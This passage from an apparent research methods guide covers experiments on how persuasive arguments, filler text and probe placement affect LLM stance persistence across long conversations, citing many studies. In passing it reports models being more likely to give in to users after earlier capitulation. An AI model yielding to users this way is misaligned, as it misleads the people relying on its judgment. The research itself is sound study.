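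Their measure, the targeted persuasion score, is the distance between the model's rating and a chosen target without the reviews, minus the same distance with the reviews. The score uses the probabilities of all the ratings, but single ratings are enough to illustrate it. In their other tests of positive reviews, Nguyen and colleagues set the target at 9, and the result here makes sense only with the same target. Suppose the model rates a film 5 on its own and 8 after the reviews. As shares of the nine-point scale, the distances are 4/9 and 1/9, so the score is 0.33. If moving the negative review lowers the rating to 7, the score falls to 0.22. A lower score therefore means that the ten reviews together move the model less toward the top rating, and that the negative review has more influence.

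In all four sizes of Qwen2.5 that Nguyen and colleagues tested, the score was lower when the negative review came first or last than when it came in the middle. The effect was most prominent in the smallest model and less clear in Google's Gemma 7B. The ratings the models actually gave showed no such pattern, so a probe that records only the model's top answer can miss a real position effect. If the interface doesn't reveal probabilities, the next best option is to ask the probe question many times and average the ratings.

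*Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect when models compared two arguments. It used pairs of replies from a debating forum, where one reply had changed the original poster's mind and the other had not. Asked which was more persuasive, LLaMA-3.1-8B picked the successful reply 81.67 percent of the time when that reply came second, but only 30.70 percent of the time when it came first. The model therefore chose the second reply about 69 percent of the time even when that reply had not changed the poster's mind. For the other three models, accuracy differed by 41 to 54 percentage points between the two orders.

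The models strongly preferred the later text, but this isn't evidence about their stance, because they were judging other people's messages, not giving their own views. A tendency to answer "Message 2" would produce much the same numbers.

Two other tests, both with short prompts, found almost no effect of position. In *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025), Zhao, Li and colleagues had one model argue for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. They replaced the reasoning that normally went with the message with a text of exactly 362 tokens, which stated the conclusion one to ten times and was otherwise meaningless padding. Qwen2.5-7B adopted the wrong answer in 72.4 to 74.9 percent of cases, whether the conclusion was at the start, middle or end of this text. However, the conclusion could move by only a few hundred tokens, and the padding had no content that could compete with it.

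In *Token Optimization and Context Window Management in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, Shamay (2026) had models score the relevance of ten workplace messages in prompts of about 2,000 to 3,000 tokens. Models did slightly better when the important messages came at the end rather than the start, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Placing them in the middle caused no detectable dip. However, an exploratory run with thirty messages suggested that important ones could get buried.

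In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026) found that position had large effects even within a single short prompt. Ni tested Qwen3.5-27B on questions that it otherwise almost never got wrong, adding a note in favour of a wrong option. When the note merely asserted the answer, it did the most harm right before the model's reply, where the error rate was 21.7 percent, compared with 10.9 percent when the note was in the system prompt. When the note also contained a persuasive false argument, the pattern reversed, with an error rate of 67.2 percent when the note came before the question and 40.4 percent when it came after the answer options.

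Ni's result is the best reason not to use bare assertions in place of arguments in a placement study, because the two can have opposite position effects. It also affects where the researcher should get the fresh baseline. If the researcher opens the conversation by asking about library fines, the arguments come after that question at every placement. If the baseline comes from a separate conversation, the main conversation has only one question, and the arguments come before it. On Ni's evidence these are different experiments, and the second is easier to interpret because the main conversation contains no earlier answer.

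### The AMEL experiment

*AMEL* (accumulated message effects on LLM judgments) contains the placement test that looks most like a persistence experiment. Temkit wanted to know whether rejecting ten items in a row biases a model's judgment of the eleventh. This matters because running many items through one conversation is cheaper than starting a new conversation for each.

The main experiment covered twelve models, from small open ones to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. They gave yes-or-no verdicts on whether code was ready for use, whether a comment was appropriate, and whether a meal was healthy. Each of the 63 test items appeared both alone and after a history of 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier verdicts. These histories were 90 percent "no", 90 percent "yes", or neutral, with equal numbers of each. Temkit ran each combination ten times and measured how far the share of a target answer moved from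 the baseline. The usual answer changed in 15.3 percent of the combinations.

Histories of 50 turns had about the same effect as histories of 5, and the correlation between length and effect was −0.001 (p = 0.92). Temkit concludes that the effect is complete within five turns, though the experiment had no shorter histories. The longer histories also contained more one-sided verdicts, which could have offset some dilution. The near-zero correlation may also miss small changes. When Temkit measured answer probabilities directly in Llama 3.2 3B, they did differ between 5 and 50 turns.

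In the placement experiment, each conversation had 50 turns, of which 45 were neutral and five had "no" verdicts. The five came at the start, at the end, or at turns 1, 13, 25, 37 and 50. The average shifts were −0.36, −0.39 and −0.38 respectively, and did not differ significantly (p = 0.91). For comparison, five "no" turns alone gave −0.32, and fifty turns of mostly "no" verdicts gave −0.39. Temkit concludes that the five turns can come anywhere in the conversation, and that position-dependent attention can't explain the effect.

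This result isn't enough for persistence researchers to stop worrying about placement. The experiment used only two small models, GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B, and tested only code review. The turns were short and contained verdicts attributed to the model itself, with no user arguing for anything. A p-value of 0.91 also doesn't show that the placements have equal effects. That would take a confidence interval narrow enough to rule out any difference that matters.

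A more specific problem is that no condition placed the persuasive turns only in the middle. A U-curve predicts strong effects at both the start and the end, which is what Temkit found, and even the spread-out condition included the first and last turns. Placing five turns together around turn 25 would have tested for middle neglect, which the existing conditions barely test.

The most serious problem is that the placement experiment has no control with only neutral turns. Elsewhere in the paper, Temkit reports that 50 neutral turns, with no block of "no" verdicts, shifted the same two models on code review by −0.30 (GPT-4.1 Nano) and −0.45 (Llama), an average of about −0.38. (The shifts were much smaller when the earlier turns were trivia questions.) That average is almost exactly the size of the shifts in the placement experiment. The five "no" turns may therefore have added nothing, in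 which case their position would make no difference.

Even the direction of the shift is unclear. After neutral or mostly "no" histories, the target answer is "no", so by Temkit's definition a score of −0.36 means that "no" answers became 36 percentage points less common. But the text describes negative scores as a move toward "no". The definition probably gives the right direction, because in the direct measurements of probability, "yes" became more likely after every kind of history, including mostly "no" ones. If so, the models were responding to the presence of a history of verdicts rather than following the verdicts in it. The neutral twin is meant to remove this generic effect of history.

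### How flat and curved results can both be right

If a better-controlled version of AMEL still found no effect of position, that wouldn't contradict the retrieval studies, because the two tasks depend on the context in different ways.

A retrieval question depends on one passage, whereas every verdict in a set reflects the set's general tendency. If text in a bad position has a 50 percent chance of influencing the answer, a single fact placed there will have no influence half the time. With five verdicts that all point the same way, and independent chances, the probability that at least one influences the answer is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97 percent. A history like this could seem unaffected by position even in a model with a strong U-curve.

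Veseli and colleagues provide some support for this view. They paired each reasoning question with a simpler one whose answer was stated in the text. When a model got the simpler question right, its accuracy on the reasoning question varied little with the text's position, and for some models hardly at all. When it got the simpler question wrong, its accuracy dropped sharply if the text was in the middle of the context. Most of the position effect therefore came from failing to find the text rather than from giving it too little weight once found. In AMEL, the earlier turns were short and had the same form as the final question, which should have made them easy to find.

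An argued stance is somewhere between these cases. The library block makes three points in favour of fines, and a model that uses any one of them has some reason to agree. But if the point about lost stock accounts for most of the effect, the stance depends on a single sentence, and the stance's placement curve should look more like the curve for the Tuesday closing. A researcher can test this with two blocks of equal length and similar uptake, one built around a single decisive fact and the other around several independent reasons. If access limits the effect, the first block should lose much more of its effect than the second when placed in the middle of the conversation.

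## Choosing the filler around the persuasive turns

The placement experiment changes the position of the arguments but keeps the filler the same, so its results hold only for that filler. Filler is also a treatment, because it can change the model's answer even when it is unrelated to the topic.

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), for example, models judged personal disputes from an online forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Adding unrelated neutral text to GPT-4.1's prompt changed the probability of a "not in the wrong" verdict by an average of 2.57 percentage points, while unrelated negative text changed it by 11.85. These averages ignore direction, so they show that negative text affected the verdict more, but not that it made the model harsher.

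### How filler takes attention from an argument

A transformer has many attention heads, each of which computes its own attention weights. For the token it is processing, a head gives every earlier token a score and then converts the scores into shares of its attention. The share that goes to a persuasive passage is

a* = exp(s*) / (exp(s*) + Σ exp(s_j))

where s* is the passage's score and the s_j are the scores of everything else. Because of the exponentials, a token that scores one point higher gets 2.7 times as much attention.

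If the passage counts as a single item with a score of 6, it contributes exp(6), or about 403, while a filler token with a score of 0 contributes exp(0) = 1.

| Text around the passage | Calculation | Passage's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens scoring 0 | 403 / (403 + 1,000) | 29% |
| 10,000 tokens scoring 0 | 403 / (403 + 10,000) | 4% |
| 1,000 tokens scoring 0, plus five rivals scoring 6 | 403 / (403 + 1,000 + 5 × 403) | 12% |

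Dilution causes the fall from 29 to 4 percent, and competition causes the fall from 29 to 12 percent. Each rival receives as much attention as 403 neutral tokens, so five rivals have the same effect as about 2,000 extra tokens of neutral text.

A passage that closely matches the probe is diluted little by neutral filler, but much more by text that matches equally well. If the passage scores 12 instead of 6, its share of attention is 99 percent among 1,000 neutral tokens and 94 percent among 10,000. Five other passages that also score 12 would cut it to 17 percent.

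These figures describe one simplified attention head. A real model has hundreds of heads, an argument covers hundreds of tokens with different scores, and later layers recombine the outputs of earlier ones. The figures illustrate the mechanism but don't predict how far a stance will fall.

Measured attention scores differ widely between kinds of filler. *The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) examined the heads in Llama-3.1-8B most responsible for finding relevant text. The passage with the answer outscored a repeated sentence about green grass and blue sky by about 7 to 10 points, but it outscored Wikipedia passages on the same subject that did not contain the answer by only 2 or 3. On average the two kinds of filler were 5.83 points apart, so one token of related text received as much attention as about 340 tokens of the repeated sentence. If a tenth of the filler is related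 to the question, that tenth receives about 97 percent of the attention that goes to filler.

Most of the harm comes from the first small amount of related text. In one test by Gao and colleagues, the total length stayed at 128,000 tokens while the related share rose from 0 to 100 percent. For Qwen2.5-7B, 58 percent of the total accuracy loss had occurred by the time the related share reached 10 percent. A stance researcher who wants to vary competition from related text should try shares such as 0, 2 and 10 percent, because testing only 0, 50 and 100 percent would miss the steep early decline.

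Neutral text doesn't all score exactly 0, and some of it will match the probe by accident. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues, 2026) models filler scores as random draws from a bell curve. The highest of N draws then grows about as fast as √(2 ln N) standard deviations, which is 3.7 for 1,000 tokens and 4.8 for 100,000. A very long neutral filler is therefore a little more likely to contain text that competes by accident, which makes dilution harder to distinguish from competition. Real scores are not independent draws, as the paper acknowledges, but the link between filler length and accidental matches doesn't depend on the exact curve.

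### Does length do harm by itself?

A researcher can add as much neutral filler as the design needs, and attribute any loss of stance to something else, only if length alone does no harm. Otherwise, even perfectly neutral filler will produce false decay. Two studies reach nearly opposite conclusions about whether length alone does harm.

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) separated the evidence from the question in short problems with up to 30,000 tokens of filler. The first filler they used was essays by the programmer Paul Graham. Llama-3.1-8B could still recite the evidence and the question word for word in 970 of 1,000 problems from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, but its accuracy on those problems fell by 24.2 percent.

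They then replaced the essays with spaces, and finally masked the filler. Masking stops the model from attending to the filler but keeps the position numbers, so the question still comes 30,000 positions after the evidence. In the formula above, masked tokens add nothing to the sum, so dilution cannot explain any loss that remains. With the filler masked, Llama's accuracy still fell from 62.8 to 41.7 percent on MMLU, and from 97 to 47 percent on adding three numbers from a list of fifty. Mistral 7B, another small open model, lost between 7.9 and 34 points on the four tasks.

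In a further test, Du and colleagues put the spaces before the evidence, so the evidence came right before the question. This arrangement corresponds to the left-hand column of the grid. Accuracy still fell by up to 20 percent for Llama and 17 percent for Mistral, which recency can't explain.

Larger commercial models were mostly more robust. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost one point on MMLU, and Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on school mathematics. But a Claude model fell from 82.2 to 14.6 percent on MMLU. Guessing would have scored about 25 percent, so the model had probably stopped answering in the expected format. This failure is a reason to be wary of using spaces as filler.

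*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, November 2026) gives the opposite case. Each input contains one statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ends by asking for the river's code. The evidence, its position and the total length stay the same while the surrounding text changes. Neutral filler is random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. Competing filler is more statements in the same form, giving codes for rivers and other nouns. In a third condition, the neutral filler is present but masked.

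With 32,000 tokens of visible neutral filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the right code 96 to 99 percent of the time. When Liu masked the same filler, accuracy was 48 to 54 percent. Masking random-number filler lowered accuracy by 46 points, while leaving the numbers visible did not lower it. With competing statements as filler, accuracy was 11 to 21 percent at all lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

Liu concludes that masking is a poor control for length. Masking leaves long gaps in the position numbers, which did not occur in training, and the gaps themselves may lower performance. This weakens the strongest evidence that length alone matters, though the losses with spaces as filler still support that claim.

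The study also measured attention, using the eight heads that attended most to the evidence in a short input. Depending on the model, the evidence received 51 to 77 percent of these heads' attention in the short input and 17 to 31 percent among competing statements. Across 126,473 trials with five models, this share explained 35 to 58 percent of the variation in how much the model lost, while input length explained 2 to 8 percent. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the share dropped to about 35 percent, then rose steeply. If a stance behaves the same way, it could look stable at several filler lengths and then collapse at the next longer one. But Liu observed attention without altering it, so these figures don't prove that the lost attention caused the errors.

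In the competing condition, some of the competing statements give the river a different code, because there are only 51 nouns. An input of 32,000 tokens has about 50 of these statements on average, and nothing marks one code as the true one. Liu measures losses in nats, where a loss of one nat divides the probability of the right answer by 2.7. The median loss at this length was 4.76 nats. A model that divided its answer evenly among 51 or 52 conflicting codes would lose about 3.9 nats. So most of the loss is what one would expect from a model that found every statement but had no reason to prefer any of them, which is a different failure from overlooking the evidence.

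The neutral filler consisted of random numbers and a repeated sentence, which are probably much easier to ignore than a contract or an account of someone's holiday. The retrieval tests used one synthetic task and five models of at most three billion parameters. One of these models, OLMo-2-1B, fell to 91 percent accuracy after only 2,048 tokens of neutral filler.

The study leaves the question open for reasoning. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1 percent on MMLU without filler. With 4,096 tokens of filler, it scored 57.5 percent when the filler was visible neutral text, 53.9 percent when it was masked text and 36.0 percent when it was spaces. Liu did not test visible neutral text on MMLU at greater lengths, so there is no result to compare with those of Du and colleagues at 30,000 tokens, where they found the most serious losses.

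Another experiment by Gao and colleagues complicates the claim that added length does little harm. They started with 131,000 tokens, a fifth of them from passages related to the question and the rest from random Wikipedia articles. As they removed only random passages, down to about 47,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B improved about as much as they did when the researchers started with mostly related passages and removed those instead. The amount of related text had not changed, so the random articles must have been doing some harm. The ratio of 340 to 1 would predict almost no improvement, but it applies to a repeated sentence, and ordinary prose may well do more harm.

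*GraphNIAH* (2026), a benchmark that tests newer models on reasoning about networks of linked items inside long inputs, found no significant effect of length between 200,000 and 922,000 tokens. GPT-5.6-Luna's scores stayed between 38 and 44 percent. Gemini-3.8-Flash's score fell from 71 to 60 percent, and a larger test might show that this drop is real. Filler type also made no clear difference. Gemini scored 88 percent with essays and 72 percent with code, but no pair of filler types differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons.

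Answering a stance probe falls somewhere between looking up a code and solving an exam problem, because the model has to both find the arguments and weigh them. The researcher can't safely assume from the retrieval results that 30,000 tokens of neutral conversation have no effect, or from the masking results that they have a large one, and so has to measure the effect with visible text in the model under study.

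### Shortening a conversation without losing the arguments

A researcher can also vary length by cutting down a long conversation, but this may remove all or part of the arguments.

*Distractor-Aware Truncation* (Arjmandi, 2026) compares two ways of shortening an input. One removes the middle, whatever it contains. The other first identifies the signal, the text needed for the right answer, and removes only other text. In the BABILong benchmark, the signal is a handful of sentences about people moving between rooms and carrying objects, scattered through prose from old novels.

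Cutting three quarters of the input from the middle lowered GPT-5.5's score from 92.1 to 30.8 percent, because all the needed sentences survived in only 0.8 percent of the samples. When Arjmandi cut the same amount but kept the needed sentences, GPT-5.5 scored 95.0 percent, compared with 93.3 percent for the full input. Two smaller models improved, Claude Haiku 4.5 from 19.6 to 27.9 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 32.5 to 42.9 percent.

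So the novels lowered the smaller models' scores and had little or no effect on the larger models' scores. Arjmandi attributes Claude Opus 4.7's lack of improvement to a ceiling effect, but the model scored about 72 percent, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. The inputs had a median length of only about 7,000 tokens, so these results don't show what happens with very long inputs.

The same mistake is easy to make with persuasion. Suppose the arguments for library fines are in the middle of a conversation, and the researcher halves the conversation by deleting its middle. The model goes back to opposing fines because it no longer has the arguments, but the result looks like an effect of length.

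Signal is harder to identify for a stance than for a benchmark with an answer key, because text outside the persuasive block can also sustain the stance. Even an answer key may not identify all the text that matters. On a benchmark of long conversations, Sonnet's score fell 11.2 points when Arjmandi deleted some turns but kept every turn that contained the answer, perhaps because the deleted turns had helped the model tell similar requests apart.

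One check is to delete only the supposed signal. The answer should then return to what the model gives after the filler alone. If it stays at 60 when the filler alone gives 25, some of the remaining text still supports fines, and the researcher has mislabelled it as filler.

### Filler that resembles the question

Filler that has the same form as the probe can interfere even if its subject is different. Temkit tested this by replacing the 50 balanced verdicts in his neutral history with 50 factual questions and answers, such as one about the capital of France. He kept the same 21 pieces of code for the models to judge.

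| Model | After 50 balanced verdicts | After 50 factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | −0.30 | −0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.45 | −0.18 |

The figures are average shifts from the answers the models gave with no history. For each model, the difference between the two histories is statistically significant. The shift of −0.05 is not significantly different from zero, but the shift of −0.18 is, so even trivia changed the smaller open model's judgment of code.

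This comparison keeps the number of turns constant but changes several other things. The balanced verdicts are about code and use the same yes-or-no form as the test. They are also probably much longer, since a question about a capital city takes about ten tokens and a code sample takes far more. The subject, form or length could explain the difference. To separate them, a researcher could use yes-or-no questions about geography, padded to the length of the code samples.

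Experiments by Ghaffari and colleagues suggest that the filler's form matters more than its subject. They hid one record among 299 others, with the total length fixed at about 20,000 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 answered every question correctly when the other records were unrelated or described a different attribute from the same subject area. When all the records followed the same template and described different people or things, Claude's accuracy fell to 88.9 percent and GPT-4.1's to 96.7 percent. Only Claude's drop was statistically significant.

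Liu found almost no harm from adding statements that had the same form as the evidence but were about a different noun, but the test added at most five. A few exchanges in the probe's format may therefore be harmless even if hundreds are not. For the library experiment, this means avoiding filler in which the user keeps asking for ratings from 0 to 100 on any topic.

Filler with unanswered questions can lower accuracy more than filler with answered ones. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a school mathematics problem in the middle or at the end of three kinds of filler: similar problems with worked solutions, similar problems without solutions, and ordinary prose. At 64,000 tokens, Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash scored 88 points lower in the middle than at the end when the filler had worked solutions, but 2 points higher when it was prose. DeepSeek-V3.2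 scored no lower in the middle with worked solutions, but 22 points lower with unanswered problems. Among the first five models tested, 76 percent of the wrong answers in the middle position matched the answer to one of the filler problems.

The drop in the middle was therefore partly caused by the filler, and a placement curve measured with one filler may not hold for another. Even with prose filler, Qwen2.5-7B lost 30 points at 64,000 tokens. Stance experiments are partly protected from this problem because the probe always comes last, whereas Zhang and colleagues moved the question. Still, every question in the filler should have an answer before the next turn begins.

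A better comparison replaces one kind of real text with another. In *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) gave small models a question and twenty 50-word excerpts, one of which contained the answer. In the hard version, the other nineteen were those that shared the most distinctive words with the question. In the easier version, they replaced fifteen of those nineteen with excerpts from the same collection that had much less in common with the question. Microsoft's Phi-2 gave exactly the right answer 24.5 percent of the time in the hard version and 30.5 percent in the easier one.

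Phi-2 scored 52.5 percent when given only the right excerpt, so the replacement recovered 6 of the 28 lost points. Four strong competitors remained, so the other 22 points are not all due to length. The effect also depended on the excerpts. When they were 80 words long instead of 50, Qwen2.5-1.5B's gain in exact answers shrank from 4.5 points to zero. But both versions use fluent, natural text of nearly the same length, so the gain can't come from one filler being stranger than the other. Repantis and colleagues chose this design partly to avoid that weakness of artificial filler.

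### Comparing the candidates

Any filler changes something besides the conversation's length. The table compares each of seven candidate fillers with a baseline, the same conversation without filler, and assumes that the researcher has matched the fillers' token counts.

| Filler | What it keeps constant | What it adds | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked tokens | All the text the model can attend to | Long gaps in position numbers | Extra check on open models |
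| Whitespace | Meaning and subject matter | An unnatural input that may disrupt the answer's form | Extra check only |
| Nonsense text | Topic and opinions | A break in coherence; text that may be unusually easy to ignore | Estimating the least harm length can do |
| Factual questions | Ordinary turns; no new opinions | A run of short, factual answers | Main filler |
| Unrelated tasks | Ordinary turns and a realistic mix of lengths | Changes of subject, vivid content, accidental rivals | Main filler |
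| Opinionated text on other topics | Ordinary turns and an argumentative tone | Mood, related values, practice in agreeing or disagreeing | Testing whether any argument has the same effect |
| Counter-arguments | Subject, tone and style | Reasons to abandon the stance | Separate test of competition |

Masking requires control over the model's internal calculations, which commercial interfaces don't offer, and its results are hard to interpret because of the dispute over position gaps. Whitespace works through any interface, but users rarely send 30,000 spaces, so the test is unlike ordinary use. Nonsense text interrupts the conversation, so a stance that fades after it might have lasted through an ordinary chat of the same length.

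Factual questions and unrelated tasks look most like real conversations. Factual questions are easy to check for hidden opinions, but filling 30,000 tokens takes hundreds of them, and after giving that many short, confident answers, the model may answer the probe in the same manner. Unrelated tasks, such as summarising a contract, fill the space in fewer turns but add more content that the researcher has to check.

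Opinionated text on other topics is risky as main filler because its arguments can carry over to the topic being tested. An essay against speed cameras isn't about libraries, but its complaints about petty penalties also apply to library fines. A text need not be aimed at the model to move its answers, as in the reading tests by Geng and colleagues. Opinionated text is still useful as a comparison. If arguments for longer school holidays move the library answer as much as arguments for library fines do, the model is responding to persuasion in general.

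Counter-arguments shouldn't count as filler. Suppose a model's rating of fines drops from 80 to 40 after 2,000 tokens of arguments against them. The new text may have drawn attention away from the earlier arguments, or the model may have used both sets and given more weight to the second, much as a person might after hearing the other side. A probe can't distinguish these cases, so an experiment that uses counter-arguments to add distance between the persuasive turns and the probe will count a reasonable change of answer as forgetting.

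### Selecting and testing the filler

The researcher should first match fillers on token count and number of turns. Tokens have to be counted with the tokenizer of the model under test, since models divide the same text differently. Liu's four-digit codes took five tokens in Qwen and three in Llama. Two fillers of 30,000 tokens still differ if one has twenty exchanges and the other four hundred, or if the user writes most of one and the model most of the other. If factual questions are too short, the researcher can ask for paragraph-long answers and script them so that they stay the same in every run.

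The researcher next screens the candidate filler for content. A search for words such as "library", "fine" and "late" will catch the obvious problems. A ranking by shared vocabulary, of the kind Repantis and colleagues used to find their competitors, can then order the candidates by similarity to the persuasive block, so that the researcher can pick the least similar. Neither method catches an essay about speed cameras, so a person or another model should also read each exchange and judge whether it gives any reason to favour or oppose fines. The same reader can reject text that has a strong mood, unanswered questions or requests for ratings.

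The filler also needs a separate check for details that could interfere with the recall question about the branch's Tuesday closing. If the trip to Norway includes a museum that closes on Mondays, the model may confuse the two and answer "Monday", even though it can still use the arguments about fines. The researcher would then underestimate the model's access to the persuasive block and might conclude that the model had adopted the stance when it was only drawing on arguments it could still access.

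The experiment should use at least two types of filler that have different faults, such as factual questions and unrelated tasks. Suppose the arguments raise the rating by 60 points when the conversation contains nothing else. The effect is 50 points after 30,000 tokens of factual questions and 30 points after 30,000 tokens of tasks. The 20-point difference comes from the kind of filler, since length and distance are the same. The 10-point loss found with both fillers could come from length, distance, or some property the fillers share. With only one filler, the researcher would have reported a loss of either 10 or 30 points as the effect of a long conversation.

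Using the two types of filler in separate conversations is better than mixing them, because a mixture gives only an average and hides the difference between them. Every topic and placement should appear with both types. Otherwise the filler could change the shape of the placement curve, as it did for MiMo-v2-Flash, and the researcher would be unable to tell.

Finally, the researcher should test the filler without any persuasive block and compare the answer with the fresh baseline. If the model rates library fines at 20 with no history and 22 after the filler, the filler is probably good enough. If the rating after the filler is 35, the filler is shifting the model's stance by itself and needs replacing. Subtracting the 15 points afterwards doesn't fully fix this. A filler that pushes every answer upward leaves less room for the arguments to have an effect, and it may also change how the model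 responds to them, which subtraction can't correct.

This test has to cover every model in the study, at the longest length the experiment will use. OLMo-2-1B and Qwen2.5-7B both had trouble with filler that other models handled well, and a filler that is harmless at 2,000 tokens may not be at 60,000. The test also has to be large enough to detect a shift that matters. A researcher might decide in advance to accept a filler only if the whole confidence interval for its average shift from baseline falls between −3 and +3 points.

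The researcher should settle on the filler before seeing any results with the persuasive block. With seven candidates and several models, some combination will almost certainly make the stance look durable and another will make it look fragile, so a researcher who chooses afterwards can get either result without intending to.

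## Probing at several distances and keeping dose apart from length

Once the filler is chosen, the researcher can measure the stance effect at several distances and plot a persistence curve. Eight distances between the end of the arguments and the probe are enough for a first study: 0, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 tokens.

Doubling the distance each time puts most of the probes where the effect is likely to change fastest. If the model splits its attention evenly across tokens, the share on the 800-token argument for library fines falls to 17 percent after 4,000 tokens of filler, so a researcher who probed every 4,000 tokens would miss most of the fall.

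The main series of probes in *ContextEcho* began at step 100 of a coding session, by which time most of the drift had already happened in some models. To find the onset, *ContextEcho* then probed at steps 1, 5, 25, 100 and so on up to 1,500. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap from the control was 0.04 points at step 5 and 0.68 at step 25, on a scale from 0 to 3. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it was 0.24 at step 1 and 0.64 at step 5. A pilot with five responses per point had put Haiku's gap at 0.60 from the first step, but 25 responses per point did not confirm this, so closely spaced probes also need enough repeats to give reliable estimates.

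Even spacing is nonetheless common. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) probed conversations of just over 100 rounds at ten evenly spaced points, so their second measurement came about eleven rounds after the first.

The researcher should record turns as well as tokens. Luz de Araujo's team gave seven models the same user messages, but the models wrote replies of different lengths. The longest conversation was 60,000 tokens for one model and 110,000 for another. A curve plotted against turns would hide this difference. To test whether the number of turns matters, the researcher can fill the 8,000-token distance in two ways, with five exchanges of 1,600 tokens or with forty exchanges of 200. If the stance effect is the same in both, the number of turns matters little at that distance.

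Putting the unused filler before the arguments can produce a second curve with the total length fixed at 32,800 tokens, as along the diagonal of the grid. The gap between the two curves at each distance shows the effect of the extra earlier text.

### One probe per fork

If all eight probes were run in a single conversation, the model could repeat any of its seven earlier answers at the last probe. The arguments are then 32,000 tokens back, but the latest answer is only 16,000 tokens back. The relevant distance is to the nearest text that states or supports the stance, which here is the model's own latest answer. If the researcher plots the result at 32,000 tokens, the stance will look more durable than the arguments alone would make it.

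*Old Habits Die Hard* measures how strongly one turn predicts the next. It assigns each turn to one of two states, such as refusing or complying, and estimates the probability that each state follows itself. If the previous turn made no difference, the two probabilities would add to 1. For example, a model that refuses 70 percent of requests would refuse 70 percent of the time after a refusal and comply 30 percent of the time after complying. Across three open models and six datasets, the sum averaged 1.31. It was highest for refusals (1.57 and 1.59) and lowest for factual errors (1.12 and 1.13).

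The excess over 1 is how much more likely a model is to refuse after a refusal than after complying, so a sum of 1.59 means a difference of 59 percentage points. If only the latest turn mattered, the difference would shrink to 35 points after two turns and 12 after four, but the states two and three turns back also had a small effect of their own.

However, much of the excess may come from similarity between neighboring questions. The study put similar questions next to each other to keep the conversations coherent, and a model would refuse two similar dangerous requests even if it saw each one alone. A stricter test kept the question the same and varied only what came before it. It used one model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, and only questions that had produced both kinds of answer. The sums were 1.17 and 1.05 for refusals, 1.20 and 1.13 for giving in to the user, and about 1.03 for factual errors. An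 effect of 5 to 20 points is much smaller than 59, but still large enough to distort a persistence curve.

The same problem affects the finding that carry-over disappears when a conversation jumps between topics. The average sum fell to 1.06 when the questions were shuffled, but shuffling removes both the resemblance between neighbouring questions and any influence between their answers. The study also didn't test persuaded stances or repeat a question after several unrelated turns, so its results don't show how much a model's earlier rating of library fines would affect a later one.

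When each probe runs in its own fork, its answer never enters the main conversation and so can't affect later probes. The probe at distance 0 needs a fork too, because otherwise its answer will be in the transcript for every later probe. *ContextEcho* uses this method to probe a session of 9,643 steps at twelve points without changing it.

Each fork should introduce the probe in the same words. The *ContextEcho* probes followed a sentence telling the model to set the coding task aside for a moment. Without that sentence, Claude Sonnet 4.5's average score after the real session rose from 0.66 to 0.92. The drift remained, since this was still below the control's score of 2.10 without the sentence. But a researcher who used the sentence at only some distances would have mistaken its effect for an effect of distance.

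As in the placement experiment, the order of the filler should vary by topic, so that the contract doesn't always come right before the probe at the longest distance.

Real users see the model's answers, so their effect is worth measuring separately. In a second series, the researcher leaves the first answer in the transcript and still asks every later probe on a fork. Suppose the stance effect at 32,000 tokens is 30 points in the first series and 45 in the second. The arguments then account for 30 points, and the model's first answer adds 15.

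### A reminder that did not seem to fade

*ContextEcho* used forks to test how long a reminder keeps working. After long coding sessions, models more readily expressed personal preferences, such as a favourite programming language. The reminder, about 78 tokens long, described the model as an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences and included one example of a terse answer. A second model scored the replies to later probes from 0 (a preference stated without hedging) to 3 (the usual assistant manner).

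In the first test, the team put 0, 1, 5, 10 or 20 pairs of turns between the reminder and the probe. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3 on all five probes at every distance. But the added turns were exchanges such as "run the tests" and "done". If all were that short, twenty pairs added a few hundred tokens at most, so the test covered many turns but very little text.

A larger test with Claude Sonnet 5 used up to about 100 real session messages as filler and compared the reminder with other insertions. Three of these were placebos with the same four-turn structure but unrelated content. The table gives average scores over the near and far distances.

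| Inserted text | Average score |
|---|---|
| The reminder's instructions, before the session and again right before the probe | 2.99 |
| The reminder, once | 2.91 |
| Placebo: short numbered lists | 2.16 |
| Placebo: unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Placebo: note headings | 1.90 |
| Nothing | 1.54 |

The reminder's margin over the unit-conversion placebo, which the team calls the best of the closely matched placebos, was 0.83 points at distance zero and 0.99 at the far distance. The numbered lists from an earlier version of the test did better than this placebo, and against them the reminder's average margin would be 0.75 instead of 0.91. The margin could have grown with distance because the placebo's effect faded, even if the reminder's effect didn't strengthen.

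All three placebos raised the score by 0.36 to 0.62 points, although none mentioned preferences or identity. Comparing the reminder only with no insertion would have made its content seem responsible for an effect that other structured interruptions also have. For the same reason, a persuasive block needs a matched neutral block as a control.

The team also restated the session's original goal word for word, and the effect faded toward the level seen with no insertion. The goal of a coding session has no bearing on whether an assistant has a favourite language, so the effect that faded may have been only the general effect of an interruption. The result therefore doesn't show that reminders about goals wear off faster than reminders about identity.

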